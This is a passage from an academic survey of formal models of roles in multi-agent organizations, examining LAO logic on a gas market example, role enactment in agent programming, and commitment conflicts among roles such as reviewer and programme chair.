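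The first part of the formula is an entry requirement. If a shipper must be able to run compressors, only an agent that can run them may play the role. This guarantees that a replacement has the necessary skills, but it also means the logic cannot describe an agent that holds a role without being qualified for it. A shipper whose compressors break down stops being the shipper at that moment, regardless of its contract.

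The second part allows a role to add capabilities. Playing the shipper may give a company access to the pipeline network, and the company loses that access when it leaves the role. The monopolist's authority to put others in charge also comes with the role, much like the powers Boella and van der Torre describe.

The four notions apply in the same way to an agent acting in a role. For example, *Hₐᵣφ* means that agent *a*, in role *r*, has the capability for φ, influences at least one transition in that role, and φ is true after every such transition.

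### Being in charge, initiative and delegation

A role is in charge of the objectives that the organization has assigned to it. Formally, *incharge(O, r, φ)* is true if φ is among the objectives that *Obj* lists for role *r*.

Initiative is about what the role's players actually do. *Iᵣφ* is true if there is an agent *a* that plays *r* and

*◊(Hₐᵣφ ∨ Hₐᵣ incharge(O, q, φ))* for some role *q*.

In other words, the agent eventually attempts either to achieve the result or to put another role in charge of it. The Dignums present initiative as one part of responsibility, for which other researchers have developed much richer theories.

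Delegation follows the lines of authority. If role *r* is in charge of φ and has authority over role *q*, then an agent playing *r* has the capability to put *q* in charge of φ. The agent may not use this capability, and an attempt to use it may fail.

The Dignums then link assignment to action with an assumption that every LAO model must satisfy:

*incharge(O, r, φ) → Iᵣφ*

Four kinds of organization are defined with these notions:

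- An organization is **well-defined** if some role has the initiative for each fact it desires.
- It is **successful** if, in addition, its members have the capability to bring about each of those facts. They needn't have done so yet.
- It is **good** if the following holds for every result that the members have the capability to bring about. Whenever a group of roles has the initiative for that result, those roles have authority over roles whose players can achieve it.
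- It is **efficient** if roles pass on work that their players can't do. When the organization knows that the player of a subordinate role can do it, the superior role's player puts that subordinate role in charge.

### The gas market with its monopolist

The monopolist's role is in charge of providing gas, so by the Dignums' assumption it has the initiative. Providing gas is the only thing the organization desires, so the market is well-defined. Together, the trader, shipper and local manager can buy the gas, transport it and keep it flowing. By the known rule, this is enough to provide gas, so the market is also successful. The monopolist has authority over all three, and the Dignums conclude that the market is good.

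These conclusions are reasonable, but the last two need corrections to the printed definitions. For groups, the definition of capability requires only that a rule like "if gas is bought, transported and flowing, then it is provided" be true in the current world. In this kind of logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so a group that controls a single fact could count as capable of almost anything. The rule has to hold in every world, as it does in the definition for single agents.

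For groups of agents in roles, the definition also requires one agent in one role to be capable of the whole result. None of the three companies can provide gas alone, so the definition must let them pool their capabilities. The example also mistakenly gives the local manager's objective and capability different names, *local-transport* and *local-flow*, and it works only if these are the same fact.

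A more serious problem is that the definition of initiative covers delegating a whole task but not dividing it up. The monopolist can't provide gas itself, so to show initiative it would have to put one of the others, say the trader, in charge of the entire supply. The trader would then need to show initiative for the entire supply too, but it can neither do the whole job nor order anyone else to do it. The same is true of the shipper and the manager, given the capabilities and lines of authority in the example. The definitions of initiative and delegation should therefore let a role delegate parts of a task that together bring about the result.

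### The gas market without its monopolist

If the monopolist disappears and nothing else changes, the three companies still have the capabilities to supply gas. But no role is in charge of the supply as a whole or has authority over the others, so the market is no longer well-defined or successful.

The Dignums solve this with a network in which each of the three roles keeps its own objective, takes on the objective of providing gas and gains authority over the other two. This makes the market well-defined, successful and good again, subject to the same corrections. In their example, the trader puts the shipper in charge of transport and the local manager in charge of the flow. Each company then attempts its own part, and gas is provided if every attempt succeeds.

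The first steps don't quite follow from the definitions. The trader is in charge of buying and providing gas but not of transport, so the delegation rule doesn't give it the power to assign transport to the shipper. The assignment is also unnecessary, because the shipper's role in the new market already includes transport.

The four definitions, with the corrections above, give these results:

| | With the monopolist | Monopolist removed, nothing else changed | Network |
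|---|---|---|---|
| Well-defined | Yes | No | Yes |
| Successful | Yes | No | Yes |
| Good | Yes | Yes, for lack of a test case | Yes |
| Efficient | Yes, for lack of a test case | Yes, for lack of a test case | Yes, for lack of a test case |

The market that has just lost its monopolist counts as good because the definition applies only to results for which some role has the initiative. Nobody has the initiative for supplying gas, so nobody can be in the wrong position to supply it. A designer who wants to know whether the market works should therefore check whether it is successful before checking whether it is good.

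The bottom row differs from the Dignums' own conclusion that the network is inefficient because it doesn't know what its members can do. The formula requires delegation only when the organization knows of a capable subordinate, so an organization that knows nothing about its members' capabilities satisfies it automatically. To get the Dignums' result, the definition would also have to require the organization to know who can do what.

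The definitions of organizational types are similarly loose. In a hierarchy, a group of managers is in charge of all the organization's objectives and has authority over every other role. In a network, every role is in charge of some objective and has authority over some role. If all three companies in the new market count as managers, there are no other roles for them to have authority over, so the network also meets the definition of a hierarchy.

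### The shipper that does nothing

The Dignums introduced roles so that agents wouldn't have to share the organization's objectives. For the purposes of the logic, however, "the agent's objectives are those of the roles they enact", and the model contains nothing to represent an agent's own motives.

The logic builds in this assumption by linking being in charge to having the initiative. Suppose that the shipper's role is in charge of transport and that its only player, company *s*, collects its fee but never attempts to transport gas or delegate the job. Because the role is in charge, it also has the initiative, so some player of the role must at some point attempt transport or delegation. This contradicts the supposition that *s*, the only player, attempts neither, so no LAO model contains such a company.

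The symbol ◊ covers every path, so the link rules out even a possible future in which *s* neglects the job. This seriously limits designers of open systems, who may need to know what would happen if an unknown shipper turned out to be useless.

It also interferes with two of the reasons for having separate roles, planning for vacancies and replacing agents. Initiative requires a player, so a role in charge of something can never be vacant. LAO can represent an empty reviewer's post at a conference only if the post has no objectives. The definition also requires an agent that plays the role now to act in that role later. If the only shipper leaves before attempting anything, the definition is not satisfied, even if its successor does the job perfectly.

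On the other hand, when a role has several players, the formula is weaker than the Dignums' description of it. They write that agents playing a role always attempt to fulfil its objectives, but the formula requires only one of them to do so. If sixty reviewers share a role and one attempts the reviews, the role has the initiative even if the other fifty-nine do nothing. LAO can therefore represent a lazy reviewer who shares the role with a conscientious colleague, but not a lazy reviewer who is the only player of the role.

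The formula has another loophole, because it doesn't require *q* to be a different role from *r*. Since keeping things as they are can count as an attempt, an idle shipper could show initiative by keeping its own role in charge of transport, as long as it influenced some transition as shipper, by whatever means. The Dignums presumably didn't intend this, since they describe initiative as putting *another* role in charge. But the monopolist in their example needs the loophole, because it can't hand the whole task to anyone capable of it. Requiring *q* to differ from *r* and allowing delegation in parts would solve both problems.

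A group of roles could still pass a task around forever. In the liberalized market, each company can put another in charge of supplying gas, and that company can pass the task back. They all show initiative in LAO's sense, although none of them ever attempts to provide gas. This is a counterexample to the Dignums' claim that, in a good organization, somebody will eventually attempt whatever a role has the initiative for. Their definition of "good" ensures that an order can reach a capable company, but not that it will.

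LAO therefore separates agents from roles more fully in their capabilities than in their aims. An analyst can use it to compare two organizations that have the same structure but members with different capabilities. However, a shipper that cares about the gas supply looks the same in LAO as one that only wants the fee, unless the two attempt different things.

### Acting in a role for a private end

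Now suppose that *s* is less passive and, acting as shipper, tries to divert gas to a factory it secretly owns. If it has the capability to do this, LAO can represent the attempt as *Hₐᵣφ*, where φ means that the factory has the gas.

But an attempt made in a role is enough to give that role the initiative. The agent must be playing the role to make the attempt, and "sooner or later" includes now, so the definition of initiative is satisfied. The Dignums list this result as an axiom:

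*Hₐᵣφ → Iᵣφ*

Under the formula, the role has the initiative for whatever the shipper attempts in that role, including diverting gas to its own factory. The formula therefore doesn't restrict agents in a role to actions that support the role's objectives, although it is explained as doing so. A designer can't use initiative to tell official business from private business.

Comparing attempts with the role's assigned objectives helps a little. The diversion isn't in *Obj*, so *Hₐᵣφ* is true while *incharge(O, r, φ)* is false. But the same is true of many ordinary steps in the shipper's work, such as starting a compressor or closing a valve for repairs. The comparison identifies results that nobody assigned, but to show which of them serve a private end, the logic would need to represent the agent's own goals.

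The same problem affects the definition of a well-defined organization, which uses initiative instead of assignment. If nobody is in charge of the gas supply but a company happens to attempt it for its own reasons, the organization still counts as well-defined. The Dignums also give a simpler version, in which every desired fact must be among some role's objectives. That version is better because it depends on what the organization has decided rather than on what its members happen to do.

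### Axioms that need repair

LAO comes with 27 numbered axioms, for which the Dignums give proof sketches where they think them necessary. Axiom A13 concerns an agent with more than one role:

*play(a, r, O) ∧ Hₐφ → Hₐᵣφ*

In the logic, whatever an agent attempts, it attempts in every role it plays. The argument is that the transitions an agent influences in one role are a subset of all the transitions it influences. If a formula φ is true after all of them, it is true after those in that role.

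This overlooks the case in which the agent influences no transition in that role. Suppose one company is both trader and shipper, and the only possible change tomorrow is a purchase it makes as trader. The company attempts the purchase, so by A13 it also attempts the purchase as shipper. But an attempt in a role requires the agent to influence at least one transition in that role, and as shipper the company influences none, so A13 is false here. The Dignums had noticed the same obstacle for ability, explaining that an agent may have influence in one role and none in another.

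The axiom is correct if we add the condition that *a* influences at least one transition as *r*. Without it, the company's purchase of gas as trader would also give the shipper's role the initiative to buy gas, which would defeat the purpose of labelling transitions with pairs.

A theorem in the opposite direction has a similar fault. It states that if an agent is in control in a role and attempts something in that role, then the agent attempts it as itself. This fails when the agent's capability comes from the role. For example, *m* can give the shipper orders only as monopolist, so it can attempt this in its role but not, in LAO's sense, as itself. The missing condition is that the agent has the capability by itself, which the Dignums include in a neighbouring axiom.

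Another problem, which predates the roles, is axiom A4. Under this axiom, an agent with the capabilities for φ and for ψ has the capability for both together. If a shipper can open a valve and can close it, the axiom implies that the shipper can make the valve open and closed at the same time. Dignum and Dignum allowed such impossible combinations in a 2007 workshop version of the logic. The later version sensibly excludes them but keeps the axiom that relied on them.

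These faults look repairable, and the Dignums call their axioms only a sketch of a full system. The link between being in charge and initiative, however, is a deliberate assumption about how agents behave.

### Obligation in place of guaranteed initiative

The 2007 version helps explain where that assumption came from. It had no roles and treated agents as having no goals of their own. It also defined responsibility by behaviour, so an agent was responsible for φ if it would eventually attempt φ or attempt to make another agent responsible for it. An agent could therefore never neglect a responsibility, because an agent that would make neither attempt was not responsible for φ.

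The later version introduced *incharge* as a separate concept, which made it possible to describe what the organization has assigned without describing what anyone will do. But the link from *incharge* to initiative largely reconnects the organization's assignments with what agents will do.

Dignum and Dignum suggest a weaker link themselves. If a role is in charge of φ, an agent playing that role would be *obliged* to take the initiative, and the agent could then decide whether to do so. In symbols, with *Obl* for an obligation on an agent in a role, this could be written as

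*incharge(O, r, φ) ∧ play(a, r, O) → Obl(a, r, Iφ)*

where *Iφ* means that this particular agent takes the initiative in role *r*.

The model can now represent the idle shipper as an agent that violates its obligation. A vacant role can have objectives, because nobody is obliged to meet them until an agent takes up the role. Each of the sixty reviewers has an obligation, so one conscientious reviewer no longer excuses the rest. The definition of a well-defined organization would have to use the simpler version based on assignment, since initiative would no longer be certain.

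The Dignums acknowledge that adding obligations isn't a small change. They ask whether an agent can be obliged merely to attempt something, how anyone could check this, and whether failing after a real attempt is as bad as failing without one. For some of the theory, they refer to *A Logic For Reasoning About Responsibility*, by Royakkers, Dignum and de Lima (2010). That paper argues that a standard way of deriving what agents must do from what ought to be the case doesn't always guide their decisions adequately. It proposes using a concept of responsibility instead, within a different logic.

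The Dignums' own next extension of LAO, *A Formal Semantics for Agent (Re)Organization* (Dignum and Dignum, 2012), added actions that change the organization, so that a designer can work out which reorganization would restore a desired property. These actions can describe the change from one gas market to the other, which LAO had described only as separate snapshots.

The closest later work to the suggested repair is AORTA, a component that lets software agents reason about the organization they belong to. Jensen, Dignum and Villadsen (2017), in *A Framework for Organization-Aware Agents*, gave it conditional obligations with deadlines, which agents can deliberately violate. Jensen (2015), in *Model Checking AORTA*, illustrates them with a library. The borrower's role carries a conditional obligation to return any borrowed book by a deadline. When Bob, who plays that role, borrows *1984*,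 the obligation becomes active. If he hasn't returned the book by the deadline, the system records

*viol(bob, borrower, return(1984))*

The record identifies the agent, the role and the objective. For the idle shipper it would be *viol(s, shipper, transport-gas)*, which LAO can't express.

AORTA is a set of rules for how an agent reasons step by step, whereas LAO is a logic of what can happen in the whole environment, so AORTA is not an extension of LAO. The two are broadly compatible, and Jensen quotes the definition of a good organization as the kind of property that software should be able to check. But AORTA tests whether an agent completed its objective before the deadline, not whether it tried. It would record the same result for a shipper that struggled against a storm and failed to deliver as for one that stayed at home. LAO can distinguish these two cases but does not include obligations,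 so a full answer to the Dignums' questions would need both.

More recent logics offer parts of such a combination. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) has an expression for "agent *i* ought to see to it that", and its basic models allow an ideal that no combination of the agents' choices can achieve, so they can describe duties that an organization assigns without checking whether anyone can carry them out. But its language can't express time, and it assigns obligations directly to agents. To use it for the gas market, a designer would have to add roles and the steps from one world to the next. Obligations on groups also need separate treatment and are the subject of *Group norms for multi-agent organisations* (Aldewereld, Dignum and Vasconcelos, 2016).

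Designers of current agent systems have adopted similar ideas without LAO's formalism. *Architecting Agentic Communities using Design Patterns* (2026) represents an obligation as a token that one participant can transfer to another, with a record of every transfer. It keeps an agent's internal readiness to commit itself separate, and that readiness can't be transferred. This is close to the Dignums' original thesis, since an obligation can move to a new agent without any assumption about what that agent wants.

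*A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds a step in which the delegate consents. The agent that receives a request becomes responsible for the result only once both parties agree, and the agent that delegated the task continues to monitor it. LAO has no such step. As soon as the trader succeeds in putting the shipper in charge of transport, the logic guarantees that a shipper will eventually attempt it or try to pass it on.

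## What happens to an agent's own goals when it takes on a role?

In Dignum and Dignum's logic, a company has no goals before it becomes the shipper, so the role has no earlier goals to affect. But a programmer who writes the company's software has to account for such goals, because the agent already has some when it joins. The role adds others, and the program must keep choosing which to act on.

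*Enacting and Deacting Roles in Agent Programming* (2004), by Mehdi Dastani, Birna van Riemsdijk and colleagues, describes an agent that keeps its own goals when it takes on a role and holds the role's objectives separately. To "deact" a role is to give it up.

### Loading a role into an agent

Dastani, van Riemsdijk and colleagues define a role as a triple:

*role = ⟨information, objectives, rules⟩*

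The information is what an agent comes to believe by taking on the role, such as the commission that an auction house charges. The objectives are the states of affairs that the role is responsible for. The rules specify what the agent should do in particular circumstances, such as paying once it has won a lot.

Agents and roles both have beliefs, goals and rules, so a program can load a role into an agent. The resulting role-enacting agent has a single set of beliefs, but it stores its own goals and rules separately from those of its active role and its inactive roles.

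Storing a role's objectives separately from an agent's own goals lets the program remove the objectives when the agent leaves the role, without deleting the agent's goals. Suppose a professor's agent has the goal of getting a certain paper reviewed, and then becomes a reviewer whose role has the same objective. If the program merged the two lists, the merged list wouldn't show whether to delete the goal when the agent left the role. With separate lists, the program deletes the role's copy and keeps the agent's.

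Four operations change which roles an agent has and which one it is acting in:

| Operation | The agent's beliefs | The role's objectives and rules |
|---|---|---|
| Enact | Gain the role's information | Enter the agent's storage as inactive |
| Activate | No change | Start to guide what the agent does |
| Deactivate | No change | Stop guiding the agent but stay in storage |
| Deact | No change | Disappear from the agent |

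*Temporal Aspects of Dynamic Role Assignment* (Odell, Parunak and Brueckner, 2003) had already classified the ways an agent's roles can change over time. The operations in the table define precisely what such changes mean for a program.

As in the JADE extension, an agent can hold several roles but acts in only one at a time, so it only has to reconcile its own goals with that role.

### Selling one table to buy another

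In the 2004 paper's example, an agent sells an antique table at an auction to pay for a new one. Suppose the agent starts with €100 and the new table costs €400. The seller's role includes the information that the auction house takes a 10% commission, the objective that the winning bidder gets the lot, and a rule to hand it over after the sale. The buyer's role includes the information that payment is due the same day, the objective that the house is paid, and a rule to pay after winning.

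| After this step | Possessions | Beliefs gained from roles | Own goal | Active role | Inactive roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Antique table, €100 | None | A new table | None | None |
| Enact seller | Antique table, €100 | Commission is 10% | A new table | None | Seller |
| Activate seller | Antique table, €100 | Commission is 10% | A new table | Seller | None |
| The antique sells for €500 | €550 | Commission is 10% | A new table | Seller | None |
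| Deactivate seller | €550 | Commission is 10% | A new table | None | Seller |
| Enact buyer | €550 | Commission is 10%; payment is due the same day | A new table | None | Seller, buyer |
| Activate buyer | €550 | The same two | A new table | Buyer | Seller |
| The agent wins the new table and pays €400 | New table, €150 | The same two | Achieved | Buyer | Seller |
| Deactivate buyer | New table, €150 | The same two | Achieved | None | Seller, buyer |
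| Deact both roles | New table, €150 | The same two | Achieved | None | None |

The agent keeps its goal of getting a new table throughout the sale, although that goal isn't part of the seller's job. It has no interest of its own in whether the winning bidder gets the antique, but takes on that objective because selling raises money. Dignum and colleagues expected members like this, indifferent but useful, to be usual. Here the agent's program represents both its own goal and the role's objective.

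The last row shows that an agent keeps the beliefs it gained from a role after leaving that role. The agent still knows the commission and could use it to decide whether to sell there again, so it makes sense to keep facts of this kind.

Switching roles is more troublesome when a role gives an agent access to confidential information. Suppose a researcher's agent is both a reviewer and an author at the same conference. As a reviewer, it reads a rival's unpublished manuscript under a confidentiality rule. It then deactivates the reviewer role and activates the author role. The agent's beliefs still include the manuscript's contents, but the rule that protected them is now inactive. The contents would stay confidential only if the conference also attached the rule to the author role, or if the agent had its own rule against using what it had read.

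### Social and selfish agents

When a role is active, both the role's rules and the agent's own rules might apply. Dastani, van Riemsdijk and colleagues call an agent social if it tries the role's rules first and selfish if it tries its own first. The two types have the same goals, beliefs and rules.

The order can still change the result. Suppose the agent has €550 and has just won the new table with a bid of €400. A shop next door sells a chair for €300, and one of the agent's own rules is to buy such a chair whenever it has the money. The social agent pays the auction house first, which leaves it €150, so it can't buy the chair. The selfish agent buys the chair first and can't pay for the table with the €250 it has left.

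With €700, both agents would end up with the table, the chair and no debts. So an organization can't learn much from the labels about how well an agent will serve it, because even a selfish agent can be an excellent employee if its own rules rarely apply.

The order in which an agent applies the role's rules and its own may matter more in roles that never finish. The coffee filler that Wooldridge and colleagues describe repeats its cycle forever. If a social agent applied its own rules only when none of the role's rules applied, and there was always some coffee to make or stock to check, it would never pursue its own goals. A programmer could prevent this by having the agent apply its own rules every so often.

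*Normative KGP Agents* describes a more flexible method for a different kind of agent program. The programmer writes a theory of priorities that the agent uses to choose which personal and norm-based goals to commit to. The programmer can therefore create opportunistic agents as well as selfish and socially responsible ones. For example, an auction agent could put paying its debts above buying furniture, and buying furniture above filling in the auction house's survey.

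### How far can the goals diverge?

An agent's type determines which roles it can enact. In the 2004 paper, the type allows only roles that are logically consistent with the agent's attitudes. The agent's goals may therefore differ from the role's objectives but not contradict them, which means that no statement and its negation may both follow from the goals and objectives taken together.

This test would admit two of the following three reviewers. The first wants prestige and passes, because that goal is consistent with the objective that each assigned paper has a report. The second has the grudge from Boella and van der Torre's formal example and wants the rival's paper to have no review. This reviewer fails, because that goal contradicts the objective. The third wants the conference to reject the rival's paper whatever its merits. This reviewer passes, because a paper can have a report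 and still be rejected.

The third reviewer is more dangerous than the second because an unfair report is harder to notice than a missing one. The test compares an agent's goals only with the objectives that the role's author wrote down. If the objective were a fair report, an agent that wanted to write an unfair one would fail, but an agent that only wanted a rejection would pass, because fair reports sometimes lead to rejections.

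Logical consistency can also be too strict a test. Suppose an agent wants the dining room to be empty because painters are coming on Monday, and it is considering a delivery role whose objective is to have the new table in the dining room. As stated, the two goals contradict each other, but the agent could clear the room on Monday and bring in the table on Tuesday. Unless the goals have dates, the test rules out a role that the agent could easily play.

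Competition for time or money causes the opposite error. "The agent has the chair" and "the house has its payment" are consistent statements, so the type admits the buyer's role. The conflict is over the €550, and the test does not compare the cost of the goals with what the agent can spend. Researchers already knew of this kind of conflict. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017) reviews the causes of conflicts between goals and lists limits such as time and budget as a separate cause, citing 2002 work by Thangarajah and colleagues.

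A more sensitive test would look at how the agent intends to reach its goals. Dastani, Dignum and Dignum (2003) had studied the conditions for enacting a role a year earlier in *Role-assignment in open agent societies*. They considered agents such as personal shopping assistants, which take on a role like buyer temporarily, and how an agent's architecture and functions must change when it enters an open system.

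Günay and Yolum's *Engineering Conflict-Free Multiagent Systems* describes a role in that earlier model as a set of goals and plans. Norms produce further goals, some to achieve and some to avoid, and a conflict arises with respect to a specific plan. This changes the answer for an agent that wants to avoid having less than €200. Paying €400 at once would conflict with this goal because it would leave the agent with €150, but paying in two instalments, with income in between, might not. Whether the buyer's role is compatible with the agent therefore depends on which plans are available.

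This precision requires knowing the plans in advance, which is realistic for an agent checking itself but not for an organization that can't look inside its applicants.

### Playing a role that contradicts one's own rules

Kır, Ekinci and Dikenelli (2009), in *Knowledge Management in Role Based Agents*, object to ruling out contradictions. They point out that sociologists expect people to play roles that don't fit them. If there is no other way to reach a goal, a person may break their own rules until they reach it. They argue that software agents should be able to do the same.

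Their agents have two stores of knowledge. The passive store contains everything, including the agent's own goals and rules and those of all its roles, and it may contain contradictions. When the agent activates a role, the program selects a consistent part of this material for the active store, which the agent uses to make decisions.

To make the selection, the program uses an operator, ⊖ in the notation here, that keeps as much as possible of one set without contradicting another. If

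*S* = {*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, not-*e*} and *T* = {not-*b*, *c*, *f*, *e*},

then *S* ⊖ *T* = {*a*, *c*, *d*} and *T* ⊖ *S* = {*c*, *f*}. The set on the left gives way wherever the two conflict.

This works well when single items contradict each other. But suppose *S* contains *a* and "if *a* then *b*", while *T* contains not-*b*. Dropping either item from *S* would remove the contradiction, so there are two largest sets that could remain. The program needs another rule to choose between them.

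Kır and colleagues then take four types of enactment from Dastani, Dignum and Dignum and Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues. The earlier definition that they build on dealt with the agent's goals, and they extend it to rules and facts:

| Type of enactment | Goals and rules in the active store |
|---|---|
| Maximally selfish | Only the agent's own |
| Selfish | All the agent's own, and those of the role that don't conflict with them |
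| Social | All the role's, and those of the agent that don't conflict with them |
| Maximally social | Only the role's |

In all four types, the agent can use both its own plans and the role's. A maximally selfish agent ignores the role's objectives, but it still adopts the role's facts where they don't conflict with its own, because it needs the organization's vocabulary to communicate with the other members.

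Kır and colleagues therefore use "social" and "selfish" differently from the 2004 paper, where the agent keeps all its rules and the terms describe the order in which it tries them. In their version, the agent sets aside whichever rules lose a conflict for as long as the role is active. They note that when nothing conflicts, social and selfish enactment produce the same active store. Both versions of the agent with €550 would thus have the same store under their definitions, because buying a chair doesn't contradict paying for a table. An agent that had to handle both contradictions and shortages would need to filter its rules and order them.

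### A company with a rule against discounts

Kır and colleagues built their design into SEAGENT, a framework for programming agents, and tried it on a company that barters its unused stock. The company takes on a customer's role in two organizations. In the first, two companies swap goods directly and may set any price or offer discounts. In the second, an intermediary runs the exchange, and its rules forbid overpricing, underpricing and discounts that violate competition law. The company's own two rules are to give no discounts and to barter only for goods it needs.

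The two organizations have different pricing rules. According to Kır and colleagues, existing models would not allow one agent to hold both roles, although companies routinely trade in different markets under different rules. In their design, the company enacts both roles socially. When another company proposes a swap far below market value, the agent activates its role in the first organization. The active store then permits low prices and discounts. It still includes the company's rule about needing the goods, but not its rule against discounts.

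A selfish agent would keep the rule against discounts and leave out the role's permission. If a trading partner asked for a discount on old stock, the social agent could agree, while the selfish agent would refuse.

However, the social agent gives up more than the organization asks. The organization permits discounts but doesn't require them, so a company that never gives one is following all the rules. Its private ban on discounts would conflict with an obligation to give them, but not with a permission. If the program treated permissions this way, the company could enact the role socially and keep its pricing policy.

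The printed formula also doesn't produce the result in the example. Both customer roles extend a general "legal customer" role, which bans trade in weapons and drugs and requires licences for some goods. The formula compares the company's own rules with the customer's role and the legal customer role separately, then combines the results. The first comparison removes the rule against discounts because it conflicts with the customer's role. The second keeps it because nothing in the legal customer role conflicts with it, so the rule ends up in the active store. The program should combine the customer's role with the legal customer role before comparing the company's rules with the result.

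This design resolves conflicts every time the agent changes roles. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) proposes resolving them in advance by deciding which norms an agent should keep, change or drop. The agent then doesn't have to reason about norms while it is running and can use its resources to pursue its own goals. This suits an agent with a stable set of norms, such as a shop assistant. An agent that moves between organizations and learns each one's rules only when it joins would have to repeat the process each time.

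### When two roles conflict

A reviewer may have no private goals that cause trouble and still find the job impossible, because its roles make demands that can't all be met. Günay and Yolum analyse these cases with commitments. In their notation,

`C(x, y, q, p)`

means that agent *x* is committed to agent *y* to bring about *p* if *q* is true. A role consists of a name, the conditions that switch it on and off, and the commitments that its player has to make. For example, the role of programme committee member becomes active when submissions close and inactive when the authors have heard the result. Here the calendar switches the role on and off, whereas in the 2004 paper the agent does.

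Two commitments of the same agent conflict if their conditions can be true together but their results can't. This can happen within a single role:

`C(PCMember, Chair, PaperAssigned, PaperReviewed)`

`C(PCMember, Chair, AuthorIsColleague, ¬PaperReviewed)`

The first commits the member to reviewing assigned papers, and the second to not reviewing a colleague's paper. If the chair assigns a colleague's paper, the member has to break one of these commitments. Günay and Yolum call a role with such a conflict incoherent.

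Their remedy is to make the conditions more specific. The duty to review now applies only to assigned papers whose author isn't a colleague, and the ban only to assigned papers whose author is. This removes the conflict, but a member could now review a colleague's paper that nobody had assigned, which the original rule forbade. Changing only the duty would be enough to remove the conflict.

Some roles contain conflicts that more careful wording can't fix. Suppose members may not see who wrote a paper because reviewing is blind, but their role also includes assigning reviewers, which requires knowing the authors. Günay and Yolum conclude that the ban doesn't belong in the role. But they describe assigning reviewers as the chair's job, so that task is the one to remove.

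Two roles can also conflict even when each is coherent. A programme chair has to see the authors' names to assign reviewers, while a committee member is not allowed to see them. Günay and Yolum call such roles mutually exclusive and conclude that no agent should enact both at the same time. The designer can find these pairs before the system starts.

Some conflicts between roles have an accepted resolution. An author may not read other authors' submissions, but a committee member must read those assigned for review, and committee members may still submit papers. The designer can make the two roles compatible by stating that the member's commitment overrides the author's. Formally, two roles are mutually exclusive only if they contain a conflicting pair of commitments and neither overrides the other.

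The formulas are rather coarse, because `AuthorInfoAccessed` isn't tied to a particular paper. A chair who reviews three papers creates a problem only for those three, which a colleague could assign instead. If each formula specified the paper, a designer could forbid the conflicting combination and still let the chair review other papers. Zambonelli and colleagues wanted this kind of rule for authors who review other people's papers.

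The rule of one active role at a time doesn't solve the problem, because an agent's beliefs don't change when it switches roles. An agent that was chair in the morning and reviewer in the afternoon would still remember the authors' names.

### Commitments that don't fit into the time available

Roles can require more than an agent can do, even when they are coherent and compatible. Günay and Yolum give the example of a reviewer who is assigned five papers but has time to review only three. No two of the five commitments contradict each other, so a designer who checks only for logical conflicts will miss the problem.

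They therefore add a feasibility test. A set of commitments is feasible at a given moment if the system can still reach a later state in which the agent has fulfilled all of them. The reviewer's five commitments fail this test, although any three of them may pass. Passing shows that success is possible, but the agent may still not do the work.

Designers can't settle such questions beforehand. A professor's role may include giving lectures and presenting papers at conferences, and the two clash only if someone schedules them for the same day. It would make no sense to delete either duty from the role because of this. Günay and Yolum suggest several responses once an agent discovers the problem:

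- The professor can ask a teaching assistant to give the lecture. The assistant must be able to lecture and be free at that time. Since agents' capabilities and schedules are generally private, the professor has to ask first.
- The professor can miss the lecture and commit to giving another one later, provided that the new date doesn't cause another clash.
- The role can state which duty comes first, for example that conferences take priority over lectures. If it doesn't, the professor has to choose, perhaps by considering whose good opinion matters more or how to break the fewest commitments.

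An agent might also acquire more of what it lacks, which for a reviewer could mean more computing time.

This test detects shortages that the consistency test in the 2004 paper misses, but only among commitments, and the agent's plan to buy a chair isn't a commitment to anyone. If the agent has €550 and owes €400, the debt counts as feasible even though the agent is about to spend the money on the chair. Predicting that would require running the test on the agent's own goals together with its commitments, which the agent could do for itself before taking on a role.

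*Type Checking for Protocol Role Enactments via Commitments* (Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that automatically checks whether an agent meets a role's stated requirements when it tries to enact the role. An agent that can review papers would meet a requirement to be able to review, but this doesn't establish that it has time to review five.

### Leaving with the bill unpaid

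Dastani, van Riemsdijk and colleagues assume that an agent can always deact a role. They note that this is too permissive, since a buyer should not leave an auction without paying.

Suppose the agent in the example wins the new table, takes it home and deacts the buyer's role before paying. Deacting deletes the objective that the house has its money, along with the rule to pay after winning. The agent's beliefs don't change, so it still knows that it won the table for €400 and that payment was due the same day, but it no longer has any goal or rule that would make it pay.

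Later designs haven't removed the difficulty. In AORTA, Jensen lets an agent leave a role when it has fulfilled the role or no longer finds it useful. A buyer's role may stop being useful to the agent as soon as it has the table. Kır and colleagues likewise let an agent leave when it has achieved the role's goals or when the role has stopped serving its purpose. They do prevent an agent from leaving a role that is part of a larger role it still holds, but that rule addresses a different problem.

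Commitments are a more precise way to state what should survive when an agent leaves a role. Günay and Yolum suggest that the agent can be free of its conditional commitments, those whose conditions haven't yet come true. A bidder that has won nothing has only a conditional commitment to pay, so it can leave. Once it wins, the commitment becomes active, and they find this case harder. They ask what happens if the reviewing period ends before a committee member has delivered a report. The role no longer binds the member, so it isn't clear whether the member has violated anything.

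The two cases probably need different answers. A report that arrives after the conference has chosen its papers is of little use, so the commitment to write it could end with the role, as long as there is a record that the member failed to fulfil it. A €400 payment is still useful to the auction house if it arrives a month late, so that commitment should stay with the agent after it leaves. The house also needs its own record of the debt, since the agent's program may have deleted the goal of paying it.

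## How do an agent and an organization agree on a role?

An auction house must know what a buyer agreed to before it can pursue that buyer for leaving without paying. OperA, the model from Dignum's thesis, records such agreements as contracts. A social contract specifies how a particular agent will play a role, and an interaction contract specifies what the agents playing different roles will do for one another.

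### OperA's three models

*An Agent-Mediated Approach to the Support of Knowledge Sharing in Organizations* (Dignum, Dignum and Meyer, 2004) applies OperA to a large Dutch insurance company. The company's non-life insurance specialists worked in different units and often didn't know what their colleagues knew. The company built them a shared repository and held quarterly workshops. After about a year, a survey found that the specialists valued the workshops but hardly used the repository. They preferred to share knowledge within a trusted group, on terms they could negotiate case by case.

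The designers therefore planned a "Knowledge Market", in which each specialist has a software agent that finds partners and negotiates exchanges. They describe it with three models.

The **organizational model** describes what the owners want, without mentioning any particular agent. It contains the roles, their objectives and norms, and a shared vocabulary. It also divides the work into scenes, such as requesting a partner or negotiating an exchange. Each scene has landmarks, states that the players must reach in a set order. For example, a matchmaker must pass on a request and return a list of willing experts before the deadline, but it can choose how to look for them.

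The **social model** records which agents play the roles and on what terms, with a social contract for each agent. It may leave some roles unfilled, so OperA, unlike the Dignums' logic, can represent a vacant post that has objectives.
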